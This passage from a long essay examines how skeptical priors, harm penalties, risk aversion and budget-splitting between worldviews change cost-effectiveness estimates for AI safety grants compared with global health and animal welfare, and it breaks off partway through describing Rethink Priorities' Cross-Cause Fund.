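A normal distribution describes the cost-effectiveness of charities poorly. Vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. Under a normal distribution, fewer than one charity in hundreds of billions should be more than seven standard deviations above the median. Kaas (2013), in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, takes this point from the researcher Carl Shulman and argues that Karnofsky's examples work only because their priors make extreme effectiveness virtually impossible.

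Researchers therefore usually choose a lognormal or a Pareto prior. With a lognormal prior, the same formula applies to orders of magnitude. If the prior has a spread of σ orders of magnitude and the estimate has an error of s, the adjusted median keeps this share of the estimate's distance above the prior median:

σ² ÷ (σ² + s²)

With a spread of 1 and an error of 1.5, the share is 31%. An estimate of a thousand times the prior median falls to about 8 times the median, and an estimate of a million times falls to about 70 times. The discount grows with the estimate, but a larger estimate still gives a larger result. Very large estimates would return to the prior median, as in Karnofsky's example, only if the error in orders of magnitude also grew with the estimate.

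With a Pareto prior whose exponent is a, the result for estimates far above the distribution's minimum is

adjusted median = estimate × e^(−a × s²)

where s is now the error in natural logarithms, or 2.3 times the error in orders of magnitude. If a is 1.5 and the error is 1.5 orders of magnitude, the estimate falls by a factor of about 60 million. That sounds severe, but the factor is the same however large the estimate is. An estimate 10^20 times larger gives a result 10^20 times larger.

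Karnofsky thought that most power-law priors would support the same broad conclusions, provided that the chance of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. A power law with an exponent of 1.5 meets that condition, but if every estimate has the same error, the largest estimates still rank highest.

In *On Priors*, Dickens (2016) calculated how much the choice of prior matters. In units where cash transfers to poor households score 1, the starting estimates were 11 for malaria nets (with an error of 0.3 orders of magnitude), 20,000 for an animal welfare campaign (0.8 orders) and 10^40 for AI safety (2 orders).

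| Prior, with a median of 1 | Malaria nets | Animal campaign | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, spread 0.5 | 5.8 | 16 | 225 |
| Lognormal, spread 1 | 9.0 | 419 | 10^8 |
| Lognormal, spread 1.5 | 10 | 2,231 | 2.5 × 10^14 |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | 6.8 | 34 | 9.4 × 10^16 |
| Pareto, exponent 1.5 | 8.5 | 743 | 6.2 × 10^30 |

Depending on the prior, the score for malaria nets varies by less than a factor of two, while that for AI safety varies by 28 orders of magnitude. Dickens chose the lognormal prior with a spread of 0.5, mainly because its results looked reasonable. Under the Pareto prior with an exponent of 3, a dollar spent on AI safety would do as much good as $94 quadrillion in cash transfers, which Dickens found implausible. Dickens acknowledged that choosing a prior by its results is partly circular.

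The size of the error mattered as much as the prior. Dickens originally gave AI safety an error of 4 orders of magnitude, then halved it after deciding that the prior already covered some of the same doubts. With a spread of 0.5, halving the error raises AI safety's score from about 4 to 225.

Dickens later looked for evidence in a large set of cost-effectiveness estimates for global health programmes. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* found that Pareto and lognormal distributions both fit the estimates well, because the two differ noticeably only among the rarest and best programmes. Errors in the estimates also make the top of the distribution look heavier than it is. Health data therefore can't show which prior suits AI safety.

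### When the median and the mean disagree

The example grants show a further complication. Suppose a funder believes that the median $10 million grant saves 10,000 life-years, with a lognormal spread of one order of magnitude. It thinks that its estimate for the research grant could easily be wrong by a factor of 30 (an error of 1.5 orders of magnitude) and its estimate for the near-term grant by a factor of 2 (an error of 0.3). At the short value, the results in life-years are:

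| Grant | Original estimate | Adjusted median | Adjusted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 3.2 million | 59,000 | 370,000 |
| Near-term | 100,000 | 83,000 | 103,000 |

The research grant has the higher mean value, although the near-term grant has the higher median. After the adjustment, the research grant has only a 43% chance of being the better one, but its value remains very uncertain. It has about a 7% chance of being worth more than a million life-years, and those outcomes account for two-thirds of its mean. The near-term grant has almost no chance of being worth that much.

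A risk-neutral funder should use the mean, and both Kaas and Guy Srinivasan, a commenter on Karnofsky's post, pointed out that the median understates it. Dickens's lognormal scores are medians, so they are too low for this purpose, while the Pareto scores are means. With a spread of 0.5, the mean lognormal score for AI safety would be about 420 instead of 225.

Before seeing any evidence, the funder in the example expects a $10 million grant to save 141,000 life-years on average, because the prior includes a few extraordinary grants. That is more than the near-term grant's adjusted mean. A risk-neutral funder with this prior would choose a grant it knew nothing about over one that almost certainly saves 100,000 life-years, so adding uncertainty to the research estimate could never put the near-term grant ahead.

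Someone who finds that absurd probably has a narrower prior. The next table shows adjusted means for three priors, all with a median of 10,000 life-years and the same errors as before.

| Prior | Near-term | Research at the short value | Research at the long value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, spread 1 | 103,000 | 370,000 | 7.5 × 10^11 |
| Lognormal, spread 0.5 | 65,000 | 32,000 | 3.6 million |
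| Pareto, exponent 1.5 | 62,000 | 31,000 | 6.6 × 10^21 |

Halving the spread puts the near-term grant ahead at the short value. The last two priors are almost the same for ordinary grants. The best 1% of grants do at least 15 times as much good as the median grant under the lognormal prior and at least 14 times as much under the Pareto prior. But the two priors' results at the long value differ by 15 orders of magnitude.

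The last column is generous to the research grant, because an error of 1.5 orders of magnitude allows for little uncertainty about the long value itself. With the narrower lognormal prior, the near-term grant comes out ahead even in that column once the error exceeds about 3.3 orders of magnitude. A funder that takes uncertainty about the future seriously could easily believe the error is that large.

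### What a prior does to the order of AI safety grants

If the campaign and research grants have the same prior and error, the campaign grant stays ahead. With a prior spread of 1 and an error of 1.5, its lead shrinks from a factor of 2 to 1.24.

The order can reverse if the grants' errors differ, and at the long value the difference needed is smaller than any funder can estimate. If the research grant's error is 1.5 orders of magnitude, the campaign grant ranks below it once the campaign grant's error reaches 1.52. The quality grant starts with nine times the research grant's value, but it ranks below the research grant once its error reaches 1.55.

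This happens because the adjustment applies to all 23 orders of magnitude between the prior median and the research estimate, and most of that gap comes from the value of the future, which should cancel out. A funder can avoid the problem by applying the prior to basis points per dollar instead. If the typical grant costs $1 billion per basis point and the spread is again 1, the campaign grant's adjusted median stays ahead until its error reaches about 1.8.

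Lognormal and Pareto priors also leave out harm, because they allow only positive values. Ord noted that some health programmes do more harm than good, and the campaign grant might too. The formula can use the grant's average effect, but the prior would then rule out a negative average.

### Claims too large for one person to affect

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a reason to assign lower probabilities to claims of larger effects. Only a few people can each decide what happens to a vast number of others, so if N people exist, the chance that any particular person controls the fate of all of them is around 1 in N. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, called this reduction in probability a leverage penalty.

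The penalty cancels the size of a mugger's promise. Suppose the stranger offers to save N lives and produces evidence that is L times as likely if the offer is honest. As long as N is much larger than L, the expected number of lives saved is

(1 ÷ N) × L × N = L

The result depends on the strength of the evidence, not the size of the promise. Yudkowsky saw no better rule but remained uneasy about this one. A physicist who applied it strictly might have to reject a well-supported theory because it implied that humanity's descendants could create too many people.

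For AI safety, the penalty applies mostly to the claim that we live so early. If the long value means 10^30 lives of a hundred years each, the roughly 10^11 people born so far are about 1 in 10^19 of the total. Yudkowsky argued that ordinary experience is enough evidence to overcome even these odds, because people in a settled galaxy would not see what people on Earth see today. The exception is if later civilisations run many simulations of the present. With a million simulated versions of today for each real one, the research grant would be worth about 10^21 life-years at the long value instead of 10^27, and the campaign grant's value would fall by the same factor.

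Kaas reaches a similar conclusion. Anyone living on Earth with a vast future apparently ahead has strong evidence that they live at an unusual time. Someone who denies that the time is unusual has to explain this evidence away, for example by supposing that space settlement is impossible or that some later technology almost always destroys civilisations. Those are real possibilities, but a funder can include them directly in its estimate of the future's value.

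*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends priors that strongly penalise enormous stakes, on the grounds that refusing to pay the mugger is obviously rational. It concedes that such priors still permit some long-shot gambles.

### Severity and distance

Grilo (2024) argues in *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future* that saving a life may matter more for the long-term future when few people are left, but catastrophes that leave few people are also less likely. Grilo assumes that the importance of saving a life grows in proportion to the factor by which a catastrophe shrinks the population, and that this factor follows a Pareto distribution. Under these assumptions, saving lives has lower priority in more severe catastrophes.

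The decline is slow with the forecasts Grilo uses, which come from a tournament on existential risk. With the superforecasters' figures, saving lives in a catastrophe that leaves one person in a thousand alive has 35% of the priority of saving them in normal times. With the domain experts' figures, it has 56%. Grilo thinks both groups overstate extinction risk, and gets 12% using a personal estimate of a 0.1% risk by 2100. Even 12% is a discount of less than a factor of ten, far too small to offset the gap between the short and long values.

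The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that using a power law in the population ratio practically rules out extinction by assumption. The largest events often have a different cause from smaller ones, and a powerful new technology could be such a cause. Grilo replied that the most extreme wars and solar storms are rarer than a power law predicts. Those examples are weak evidence about AI, which accounts for nearly all of Grilo's estimate of extinction risk.

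Uncertainty also grows with distance in time. A 2023 Rethink Priorities report by David Bernard treats long-range forecasts as noisy estimates and shrinks them more as the horizon lengthens. Suppose the prior mean is zero and the variance of the error grows in proportion to time, reaching the variance of the prior after 100 years. The weight on year t is then 1 ÷ (1 + t/100). A billion years of equal value would count as about 1,600 years, which for today's population is 40 times the short value. But if the value of each year grows with the cube of time, the total still grows enormously with the length of the future, despite this weight.

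### Why charities may differ less than they seem to

The researcher Brian Tomasik suspects that many charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of at most 10 to 100, and that charities within one field differ by a factor of less than about 5. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the main reason, which is that every action has indirect effects. If two charities have direct effects of 1 and 1,000 but each also has indirect effects of 10,000, the better one does only 10% more good.

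This reasoning holds only if the indirect effects add to the direct ones. *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014) replies that the indirect effects may multiply the direct ones instead. If every direct benefit leads to the same number of further benefits on average, a charity that does 1,000 times as much good directly also does 1,000 times as much in total.

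Indirect effects matter most in comparisons with AI safety. At the long value, the research grant is worth 10^22 times as much as the near-term grant only because the near-term grant is defined as having no effect on extinction risk. If the near-term grant lowered that risk by even a thousandth as much as the research grant does, the research grant would be worth 1,000 times as much.

Kaas tried to estimate one such effect, which is that saving lives in poor countries speeds up space settlement. Kaas roughly estimates that saving one life brings settlement forward by about a billionth of a year, and that a year's delay loses as much value as a one-in-several-billion chance of extinction. At $1,000 per life saved, $10 million of aid would then be worth about as much as lowering extinction risk by 1 in 10^15. The research grant would still be several billion times as valuable, but at the long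 value, counting this effect would shrink its lead by more than twelve orders of magnitude.

### Where a prior for AI safety could come from

Karnofsky suggested basing the prior on personal experience of what actions usually achieve and on the many past claims of enormous value that came to little. Kaas doubted that either justifies a sufficiently skeptical prior, because people rarely see the global effects of what they do, and a few failed projects are only moderate evidence against a new one said to have a 10% chance of success.

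Data on charities leave a lot of room for disagreement about the prior. David Barry, another commenter on Karnofsky's post, started from an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that a charity this cost-effective was in the top 5%. If cost-effectiveness varies by four orders of magnitude across the middle 95% of charities, the median charity saves a life for $4,500. If it varies by only one, the figure is $260.

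A skeptical prior could start from the cost of reducing asteroid risk. Kaas notes that about $100 million of asteroid tracking ruled out an imminent impact of the kind that killed the dinosaurs. Such impacts happen about once every 100 million years, so the chance of one in any century is about 1 in a million. If we count that as the risk removed, the tracking cost $10 billion per basis point, 100 times the figure for the research grant. But a prior centred on the asteroid figure would be a poor guide to AI if AI is much more dangerous than asteroids. If funders disagree about how dangerous AI is, using this prior would also mean assuming an answer to that question.

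Shulman's "charity doomsday argument" is an argument against overly strict priors. If humanity has a reasonable chance of a vast future, some projects that protect it, such as asteroid tracking, must be immensely cost-effective. A strict prior rules out such cost-effectiveness, so it implies, without any evidence about physics or politics, that humanity has almost no chance of a vast future. According to a commenter on *On Priors*, Dickens accepted this conclusion, while Karnofsky avoided it by explaining that the prior was about how charities compare once all their indirect effects are counted, since a vast future would make most charities more valuable.

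Kaas offers another test of how skeptical someone is, using an imaginary coin that always lands heads if the vast future is real and preventable extinction threatens it, and is otherwise fair. The test assumes that the research grant achieves nothing unless that condition is true. At the long value, the chance of the condition being true must then be at most about 1 in 10^22 for the research grant to be worth no more than the near-term grant. Someone who started with those odds would still be undecided after 73 heads in a row, but most people would change their minds much sooner. At the short value, no such extreme belief is necessary. If the research grant is worth either its full estimate or nothing, the near-term grant is better unless the estimate has more than a 3% chance of being correct.

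Shulman also objected to fixing the distribution in advance, because evidence about the size of the future should be able to change it. Dickens suggested mixing several distributions, such as 90% lognormal and 10% Pareto, and expected this to give large estimates much more credence. With the narrower lognormal prior and the Pareto prior from the example, a research estimate of 10^27 life-years would make the Pareto distribution about 10^17 times as likely as the lognormal one, so the result would depend almost entirely on the Pareto part of the mixture.

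Funders can also apply a prior unevenly, either by discounting the same estimate twice or by using different priors for different causes. Greaves and MacAskill chose a deliberately low 0.1% risk from AI, so a funder that shrinks their result towards a prior may be counting some of the same doubts again. Dickens suggested a prior median ten times as high for helping people in the far future as for helping the global poor, because people with power care less about future people and have probably left better opportunities unused. Shulman replied that this gives full weight to one kind of evidence about neglect while the model heavily discounts every other kind. In the example with a spread of 1, a tenfold higher prior median for the research grant would raise its adjusted median at the short value from 59,000 to 290,000 life-years, above the near-term grant's 83,000.

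## Penalties for failure and harm

A skeptical prior lowers a large estimate but usually leaves it positive. A funder can also penalise bad results, either by giving harm more weight than an equally large benefit or by marking down grants that will probably achieve nothing. These penalties can turn a positive estimate negative, especially for grants that might backfire.

### How a small error in the odds changes the sign

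If the campaign grant has a chance q of backfiring, its average reduction in extinction risk, in basis points, is

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 0.6 = 1 − 1.6q

The average is 0.2 when q, the chance of backfire, is 50%, and zero when q is 62.5%. At the long value, a funder expects the grant to gain 4 × 10^26 life-years if it puts q at 60% and to lose the same number if it puts q at 65%, but nobody can estimate the odds of a political campaign precisely enough to tell 60% from 65%.

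In Rethink Priorities' 2026 walkthrough, the AI fund's risk-neutral score of 1.1 × 10^30 is a small difference between much larger gains and losses. Giving the losses five times as much weight would lower the score to about −10^32 or below.

AI safety work can backfire because companies and governments react to it. Publicity about how powerful AI could become may attract investors and military planners as well as regulators. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, which could speed up development. A campaign for strict rules may provoke companies into funding a larger campaign against them. Funders can't measure these harms any better than averted extinctions, so any figure for q is largely a guess.

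Rethink Priorities warns that a single bad action in policy work can also damage related projects. It thinks this may matter most for AI funders because several groups are trying to influence policy in the same countries, but its model does not include this effect. Rethink Priorities also assumes in the model that funds become less effective as they grow, but does not distinguish between grants becoming less likely to succeed and becoming more likely to backfire, which a funder that penalises harm would treat very differently.

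### Multiplying harms by five

The simplest penalty in the guide by Rethink Priorities, called "downside critical", multiplies every result below zero by 5. For the campaign grant, that gives

0.5 × 1 − 5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = −1 basis point

The grant goes from +2 in 100,000 to −10 in 100,000. That is −32 million life-years at the short value and −10^28 at the long value, so it ranks last in both. A much smaller multiplier would also change its rank. The grant falls behind the research grant once the multiplier exceeds 1.33, and its value becomes negative once the multiplier exceeds 1.67.

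The multiplier is the same for small and large futures, so the value of the future still cancels out when comparing two grants that affect the same risk. The guide's most cautious profile uses both the multiplier, which magnifies bad results, and the percentile rule, which shrinks the best ones.

### Weighted linear utility

Weighted linear utility makes the penalty grow with the stakes. In the version that Rethink Priorities uses, the weights for a result of size v are

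benefit: 1 ÷ (1 + v^c)

harm: 2 − 1 ÷ (1 + v^c)

The funder chooses c, and a higher c means more caution. The score is the average of the weighted results divided by the average weight, so a certain benefit keeps its full value. When c is above zero, a result of zero gets a weight of 1 and any benefit gets less, so the rule penalises the chance of achieving nothing as well as the chance of doing harm.

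Dividing the second weight by the first shows that a harm counts 1 + 2v^c times as much as an equally large benefit. With c = 0.05, that is 8.5 times at the short value and 81 times at the long value. A grant that is 20 times as likely to save humanity as to doom it therefore scores above zero at the short value and below zero at the long value, so a larger future makes the grant look worse. The value of the future no longer cancels out, and the result also depends on the unit. Counting life-days instead of life-years raises the ratio at the short value from 8.5 to 11.

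Rethink Priorities attributes the method to a 2023 paper by the philosophers Bottomley and Williamson, and says it reduces to expected value when c is 0. With the weights above, this holds only for grants that cannot do harm. When c is 0, every benefit gets a weight of 1/2 and every harm a weight of 3/2. Harms therefore count three times as much as benefits, which is enough to reject the campaign grant.

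### Risk-weighted utility and ambiguity aversion

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility adjusts probabilities. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. For a cautious person, r(p) is smaller than p. If r(p) = p², an even chance of saving 100 lives or none is worth 25 lives instead of 50.

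Suppose a donor thinks that a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people is only as good as saving 10 for certain. A risk-neutral donor would need only a 1% chance of saving the 1,000 to consider the two equally good. One function that fits the first donor's attitude is r(p) = p^1.31. The table applies this function and the other two rules to the outcomes each grant causes, using the short value and c = 0.05.

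| Grant | Risk-neutral | Harms multiplied by 5 | Weighted linear utility | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 3.2 million | 3.2 million | 670,000 | 87,000 |
| Campaign | 6.4 million | −32 million | −14 million | −12 million |
| Quality | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-term | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The risk-weighted rule puts the near-term grant just ahead of the research grant because it discounts a 1-in-100,000 chance by 97%. At the long value, all three penalties rank the quality grant first, the research grant second and the campaign grant last.

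The campaign grant's risk-weighted value depends on what the funder counts as an outcome. If the funder counts changes in risk instead of rescues and extinctions, the grant has two equally likely results, and its risk-weighted value is +0.04 basis points, less than half of the research grant's 0.1.

Ambiguity aversion applies when a funder can't settle on one set of probabilities. A common method is to calculate the expected value under every set that seems reasonable and give extra weight to the lowest. If the campaign's chance of backfiring could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, its expected effect ranges from lowering risk by 0.52 basis points to raising it by 0.12. A funder that considers only the lowest expected value would reject the grant. One that gives the lowest value three-quarters of the weight and the highest a quarter would treat the grant as lowering risk by 0.04 basis points.

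### Aversion to a bad world

The penalties described so far apply to the difference a funder's own grant makes. A funder can instead be averse to bad states of the world, whoever causes them. This aversion can favour AI safety, because extinction is one of the worst states.

If extinction risk is 10% and the funder applies r(p) = p^1.31 to the world as a whole, lowering that risk is worth 27% more than it is to a risk-neutral funder. At the short value, the research grant is then worth 41 times as much as the near-term grant, up from 32 times. The campaign grant is again worth twice as much as the research grant, because it raises humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 90.002%, while the research grant raises it to 90.001%. The 90.002% already accounts for the chance that the campaign backfires, so the rule doesn't penalise the campaign again for that risk.

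The conclusion can reverse if survival might lead to something worse than extinction. Suppose that a surviving humanity has a 70% chance of a good future and a 30% chance of an equally bad one. Survival is better than extinction on average, but if r squares probabilities, it scores slightly below extinction. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (*The Monist*, 2024) responds to this line of argument in part by arguing that even very risk-averse people need not hasten extinction, because working directly on the dangers humanity will face might be better.

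### Duffy's twelve projects

Duffy's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, which counts benefits over the next 120 to 180 years, also tests both kinds of aversion on its twelve imaginary $100 million projects. They fall into three groups:

- Scenarios 1, 2, 9 and 12 have a 20% chance of any effect. If there is one, it has a 45% chance of being harmful, and the harm is 10% to 100% as large as a success.
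- Scenarios 3, 5 and 8 have a 90% chance of an effect, again with a 45% chance that it is harmful. The harm is 10% to 60% as large as a success.
- Scenarios 4, 6, 7, 10 and 11 also have a 90% chance of an effect, but only a 10% chance that it is harmful. The harm is again 10% to 60% as large as a success.

The table gives healthy life-years per $1,000 after each adjustment. The adjusted figures are approximate conversions of Duffy's rounded log scores, and only figures in the same column are comparable. The risk-weighted column uses the 3% attitude described above, and the weighted linear column uses c = 0.05. Both of these columns count only catastrophes that a project actually prevents or causes, while the two ambiguity columns count changes in risk.

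| Scenario | Basis points removed by a success, per $1 billion | Risk-neutral | Risk-weighted | Weighted linear | Lower ambiguity aversion | Higher ambiguity aversion | Averse to bad states | Averse to bad states and ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 5 | 13 | −8 | −8 | 4 | −13 | 2.5 | −1.6 |
| 2 | 1 to 10 | 47 | −16 | −13 | 8 | −25 | 5 | −3 |
| 9 | 50 to 150 | 806 | −500 | −500 | 200 | −400 | 130 | −63 |
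| 12 | 500 to 1,000 | 6,320 | −3,200 | −3,200 | 1,600 | −3,200 | 1,000 | −400 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 5 | 88 | −16 | −6 | 63 | 25 | 13 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 to 10 | 200 | −63 | −40 | 130 | 40 | 25 | 6 |
| 8 | 5 to 15 | 422 | −130 | −100 | 320 | 160 | 63 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.5 to 5 | 188 | 2 | 32 | 160 | 130 | 25 | 16 |
| 6 | 1 to 10 | 374 | about 0 | 63 | 320 | 250 | 50 | 32 |
| 7 | 5 to 15 | 844 | −16 | 100 | 790 | 630 | 130 | 100 |
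| 10 | 50 to 150 | 8,525 | 400 | 1,300 | 7,900 | 6,300 | 1,300 | 1,000 |
| 11 | 500 to 1,000 | 67,125 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 63,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 7,900 |
| Malaria nets | – | 19 | 20 | 16 | 20 | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| Cage-free campaigns | – | 1,132 | 790 | 630 | 790 | 630 | 1,300 | 630 |

Scenarios 6 and 8 reduce the same risk, but a penalty can reverse their ranking. A risk-neutral funder slightly prefers scenario 8 (422) to scenario 6 (374). Under weighted linear utility, scenario 8 is worse than doing nothing, while scenario 6 is still worth about four times as much as malaria nets. The risk-weighted rule also makes scenario 8 negative but leaves scenario 6 at roughly zero. Both projects stay positive in the other four columns.

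Changing the harm multiplier gives a similar result. Duffy's averages imply that a harmful outcome in scenarios 6 and 8 is about 28% as large as a success. Multiplying harms by 5 would lower the estimate for scenario 8 from 3.5 basis points per $1 billion to about −0.7, but the estimate for scenario 6 only from 3.2 to about 2.8. The estimate turns negative above a multiplier of about 4.4 for scenario 8 and about 32 for scenario 6.

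Duffy considers scenarios 1 and 2 the most plausible because they make the fewest favourable assumptions, but each is negative in four of the six adjusted columns.

All twelve projects still have positive value under aversion to bad states alone. Duffy concludes that this aversion raises the value of existential risk work relative to other causes, but not every comparison in the table shows this. Scenario 6 is worth about 20 times as much as malaria nets to a risk-neutral funder, but only about 2.5 times as much to one averse to bad states. The benefit is clearer for long shots such as scenario 9, whose value becomes sharply negative under the rules that count only catastrophes prevented or caused.

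Duffy's companion report for Rethink Priorities, *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization*, compares a risky project whose effects last 100 to 1,000 years with one whose effects last 10,000 to 100,000. For a risk-neutral funder, the longer period raises the score from thousands of units per $1,000 to hundreds of thousands. Under a moderate version of weighted linear utility, the longer period lowers the score from thousands below zero to hundreds of thousands below zero.

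Penalties for failure affect ordinary charity too. The same report includes a campaign for road safety laws with about a 24% chance of success. For a risk-neutral funder, the campaign is roughly as cost-effective as malaria nets, but low to moderate aversion to making no difference cuts its relative value by at least half.

In its Cross-Cause Fund, Rethink Priorities also applies risk aversion to doubts about who matters morally. Under its current method, if there is a 50% chance that a chicken can feel pain, helping it might achieve nothing, so the help is valued less under a risk-averse worldview. This penalty doesn't apply if the chicken certainly suffers, even if only half as much as a person.

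### The case against penalising one's own failures

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that a purely benevolent person wants the world to go better and doesn't mind who improves it. In one example, Jon can help after a landslide. If it is severe, his help saves six people and 14 others die. If it is mild, his help saves two people and one other dies. Someone who cares about the size of his own contribution would hope for the severe landslide.

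That preference is harmless as long as Jon can't control the landslide, and a donor who maximises the expected difference they make avoids the more serious problems. But donors who are also risk-averse about that difference may choose an option that gives the world a lower chance of going well. For example, if a funder rejects the campaign grant because its own money might do harm, and makes the research grant instead, humanity has a 90.001% chance of survival when it could have had 90.002%.

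Donors who each penalise harm can do even worse as a group. Suppose 100 funders each consider a grant to a different campaign, and the campaigns succeed or backfire independently. If each funder gives harms five times their normal weight, none of them will pay. If they all paid, extinction risk would fall by 20 basis points on average, with only about a 0.6% chance of an overall increase. A single funder paying for all 100 campaigns could apply the same weight to harm in the combined effect and still value the programme at almost the full 20 basis points. Greaves and colleagues call this collective defeat.

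Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, objects to risk aversion more generally. People may be cautious with their own welfare, but Snowden argues that when they choose for others they should maximise expected welfare.

### What defenders of caution can say

The argument from averaging fails if the campaigns backfire together. If one hostile reaction could discredit all 100, the programme has an even chance of lowering risk by 100 basis points or raising it by 60. Multiplying the harm by 5 then gives an expected value of −100 basis points, the same total as judging every campaign separately. Rethink Priorities worries about spillovers in AI policy, and these make some correlation likely, so a funder can't assume a large portfolio removes the danger.

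Buchak's *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* treats aversion to risk and ambiguity as legitimate even for people who only want to do the most good, and shows how it affects the choice between a small certain benefit and a large unlikely one. Greaves and colleagues consider whether wanting a more meaningful life could justify caring about the difference one makes oneself. They don't claim that this concern is always wrong, but they deny that it would be pure benevolence if justified this way.

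Another response is to change the baseline. Penalties based on the difference a donor makes usually compare it with doing nothing, but it isn't obvious what that means for a large funder whose absence would itself change the field. *Better difference-making views* considers rules that treat every available option as a possible baseline. Most of these rules let a third option affect the comparison between two others. They could also support risky long-term bets even more strongly than risk neutrality does, so they might not help a funder that wanted a penalty in order to avoid such bets.

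A funder might also use the multiplier as a rough correction if it suspects it has underestimated harm. But the multiplier gives the campaign grant a score of −10 in 100,000, which is worse than the −6 in 100,000 the grant would get if it were certain to backfire. The funder could justify that score only if it believed the harm itself was larger than estimated, not just more likely. Raising the estimated chance of backfire from 50% to 65% would also be enough to reject the grant, and the funder could revise that figure after seeing how similar campaigns turned out.

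## Splitting a budget between worldviews

A funder that finds several ways of treating large figures plausible can split its money among them. With separate budgets, it doesn't have to weigh a score of 10^31 under one worldview against a score of 20,000 under another. It then has to decide how large each budget should be.

### Open Philanthropy's case for separate budgets

*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) explained why Open Philanthropy practiced worldview diversification, which means backing several worldviews instead of putting all its money behind its best guess. One example compares malaria nets, which save a year of life for about $100, with campaigns that improve a year of a hen's life for about a cent. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year matters as much as a person's, and no good if hens don't matter. A risk-neutral funder would back the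 campaigns even if it thought there was only a small chance that hens matter as much as people.

Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk-neutral, so Karnofsky's main reason for splitting its budget between worldviews was diminishing returns rather than fear of failure. He guessed that in causes such as AI risk, ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget achieves 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Giving the whole budget to the best one achieves 10 units (5 × 2), while an even split achieves 14 (5 + 9).

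This argument fails when one option is far better than the others. With the same returns, an even split achieves less than funding only the best option once that option is more than nine times as good as the others. At the short value, the research grant is 32 times as good as the near-term grant, so putting the whole budget into it would achieve 64 units, while splitting the budget evenly would achieve 41. An uneven split does better than either. If the pattern of returns holds at every scale, the best option should get ten times as much money when it is five times as good, and about 140 times as much when it is 32 times as good. At the long value, the near-term grant would get less than a cent of any budget.

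Karnofsky accepted that the argument works only for worldviews of reasonably similar expected value. Some people think work on the far future is best even if the case for it has a 99% chance of being misguided. Karnofsky replied that the way of calculating expected value is itself uncertain. With that uncertainty included, he wrote, the plausible worldviews seem to be "in the same ballpark", though this was a judgement about the estimates and did not follow from them.

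Another argument in the same post does not depend on comparing the worldviews. If people with incompatible values made an agreement before learning which of them would be rich, they might agree that a very rich person should put some money into everyone's most important causes, up to the point of strongly diminishing returns. On Karnofsky's figures, the rich person would then achieve about half as much by their own standards as they could have otherwise, but everyone else would gain far more than the rich person lost.

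The foundation also had practical reasons to split its budget, such as having staff who knew several fields and could expand any of them if it changed its mind. Karnofsky did not recommend the approach to someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or to anyone confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

About a year later, Open Philanthropy expected to give at least half of its money to work on the long-term future and something like 10% to straightforward charity, such as GiveWell's recommendations. Each part would have its own standard for grants, replacing the single standard the foundation had used.

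### Hits-based giving

Within each budget, Open Philanthropy practised hits-based giving, which means funding projects that will probably fail, on the reasoning that a rare success can make up for all the failures. In *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) introduce Karnofsky's search for past successes of this kind. They write that the Green Revolution, which averted mass famine, and the contraceptive pill came when they did because two donors made risky bets.

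Hits-based giving is risk neutrality in practice, so it does nothing to restrain large estimates. Combining it with separate budgets helps a funder check its judgement. If ten causes each have an independent 10% chance of a major success, a funder that backs all ten has a 65% chance of at least one, compared with 10% for a funder that backs only one cause. A funder with no successes in ten causes would have some evidence that it was choosing badly.

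This check is less useful for AI safety, because Karnofsky said the foundation's work on AI risk would more likely than not have no impact, and nobody can observe an averted extinction.

### Coefficient Giving's budgets in 2026

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026 and is giving about the same amount to GiveWell's recommendations. Klemin reported in the foundation's newsletter that it had committed an additional $175 million to GiveWell for 2026, and the foundation later raised the year's total to $1 billion. In the discussion *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, one commenter suspects that cuts to US foreign aid explain the increase. Another replies that the foundation's announcement doesn't mention the cuts as a motivation.

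Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published the price per basis point that an AI grant must beat, but its aim of making the last dollar equally useful in every fund implies a rough figure. If the last health grant is as cost-effective as the near-term grant, the price is $3.2 billion at the short value and $10^30 at the long value. Two budgets of about $1 billion therefore can't come from an expected-value calculation that uses the long value. They could come from a calculation that uses something like the short value, with steeply diminishing returns in AI safety, or from a judgement that both kinds of work deserve a large share.

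In 2016, Karnofsky wrote that the foundation funded each cause until returns fell sharply or the money would clearly do more good elsewhere. Staff compared grants with cash transfers to poor people where they could, and otherwise asked questions such as whether a grant would substantially strengthen the field. They funded "reasonably strong" proposals in the most promising or neglected causes and usually required "very strong" ones elsewhere. Karnofsky thought tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in a cause like AI risk over the following decade. The AI safety budget is now at least ten times that, although the field has also grown.

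### How the Cross-Cause Fund divides its money

Rethink Priorities replaces most of this judgement with a formula, although people still choose the inputs. Its Cross-Cause Fund works in five steps:

1. Researchers estimate what extra money would achieve at each recipient fund, in units such as life-years or years of chicken suffering. They also estimate how quickly the effect of another dollar falls as the fund grows.
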